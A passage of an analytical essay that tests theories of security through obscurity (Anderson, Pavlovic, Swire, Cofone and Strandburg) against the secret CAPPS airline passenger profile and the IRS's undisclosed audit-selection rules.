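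Timing can also break the tie. Suppose an owner tests a program in secret for 1,000 days and then publishes it, making flaws ten times easier to find. Attackers' rate of discovery rises tenfold on the day of publication, because the earlier testing was done at the slower speed. After another 1,000 days of testing in the open, the rate is $K/1{,}100$, still 1.8 times the $K/2{,}000$ it would have been if the program had stayed secret. Opening an old secret system is therefore riskier, for a while, than publishing it from the start.

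*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) provides some evidence that disclosure helps attackers. It compares software flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed only to a limited audience. Attacks based on the fully disclosed flaws began sooner, spread faster and reached more targets. But the study deals with individual flaws that had already been found, while Anderson's theorem is about how hard flaws are to find.

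Anderson's result does not fit CAPPS well, because a profile does not have a list of flaws that its owner can gradually repair. Any profile must exclude more than 90 per cent of passengers, or the airport will run out of staff. If the FAA had published the profile, outsiders might have suggested a better one, but it would have had the same limit.

### Pavlovic on attackers who cannot work everything out

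The computer scientist Dusko Pavlovic defended some uses of obscurity in *Gaming Security by Obscurity* (2011). Modern cryptographers assume that an attacker has limited computing power but will discover any practical method of attack that exists. Pavlovic thought this overestimated attackers. Inventing a method also takes time and skill, and a defender may be able to make it harder.

Pavlovic treats security as a game of incomplete information, in which neither side knows exactly what kind of opponent it faces. An attacker who probes a system learns about it, but the defender can also learn about the attacker from the probes. *Security By Obscurity*, mikejuk's summary on the news site Slashdot, describes Pavlovic's advice as obscurity combined with some reaction to probes.

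For CAPPS, this would have meant looking for signs that a group was testing the system and, when they appeared, changing the members' scores. Test trips would then have been risky. The approach depends on being able to recognise the members as a group, and Martonosi and Barnett criticise the carnival booth argument for leaving out this ability.

Pavlovic also hoped that "one way programming" might be possible, which would produce programs that are easy to write but very hard for an attacker to analyse. His general argument does not include an estimate of how much protection uncertainty provides. Fenaux and colleagues measured this protection for image classifiers and found a gain of about one percentage point at most.

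### Secret rules for tax audits

American law protects a similar secret in tax collection. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) scores tax returns to help decide which ones to audit. Under section 6103(b)(2) of the tax code, no law requires the IRS to disclose its standards for selecting returns, or the data used to set those standards, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. Congress added this protection in 1981.

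Judged by Swire's variables, the tax rule is easier to protect than CAPPS. Most people file one return a year, so they can test the rule only once a year, and a false return can lead to penalties. The IRS audits fewer than one in a hundred individual returns, so a filer who escapes an audit learns little about the rule. Accountants can learn more because they see the results for many clients.

Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argued in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that people often overstate the danger of gaming. Knowing a rule helps someone game it only if they can change what the rule measures without too much expense or effort, and without also changing what the authority cares about. Suppose the IRS announced that unusually large deductions attract audits. A taxpayer who responded by dropping false deductions would pay the correct tax, as the IRS wants, but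 one who hid the same income another way would be gaming the rule.

CAPPS is a harder case. Chakrabarti and Strauss suggested that such a profile might, for example, include one-way tickets bought with cash. Anyone who knew that a real profile relied on this could buy a return ticket with a card. A long travel history is much harder for one person to fake, so publishing a rule based on it would be less risky on Cofone and Strandburg's argument. But a group does not have to fake a history if it can choose a member who already has the right one, so that argument is less reassuring when attackers work in groups.

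Cofone and Strandburg also argue that decision-makers tend to prefer more secrecy than is good for society. Swire made a similar point in 2001 about government agencies, which have no competitors to punish them for hiding poor security. With CAPPS, for example, the public could not check how well the profile worked or whether it was fair.

### What the theories predict for CAPPS

None of Swire, Anderson, Pavlovic, or Cofone and Strandburg gives an airport a reason to hide how it picks passengers if the choice is purely random. Swire's and Pavlovic's models both imply that a secret profile works best when attackers cannot test it safely, although Pavlovic puts more weight on catching them when they try.

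The theories differ on what would happen if the FAA published the profile. Anderson's theorem predicts no lasting advantage for either side, but only if the profile could improve as software does. Swire's model predicts that publication would mainly help newcomers, since a patient group can already learn what it needs from test trips. On Pavlovic's view, even the patient group would benefit, because it would no longer have to expose itself by testing. Cofone and Strandburg would first ask what was in the profile and how easily people could change it.

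Real attacks are too rare to settle the disagreement, but undercover tests could help. According to Martonosi and Barnett, government testers tried to get weapons and explosives past checkpoints at 15 US airports in 2003, and staff repeatedly failed to find them. A similar exercise could give one group of testers the profile, let a second group make test trips, and leave a third with neither. If the profile flagged the first two groups about equally often, keeping it secret would add little protection against attackers willing to make test trips.
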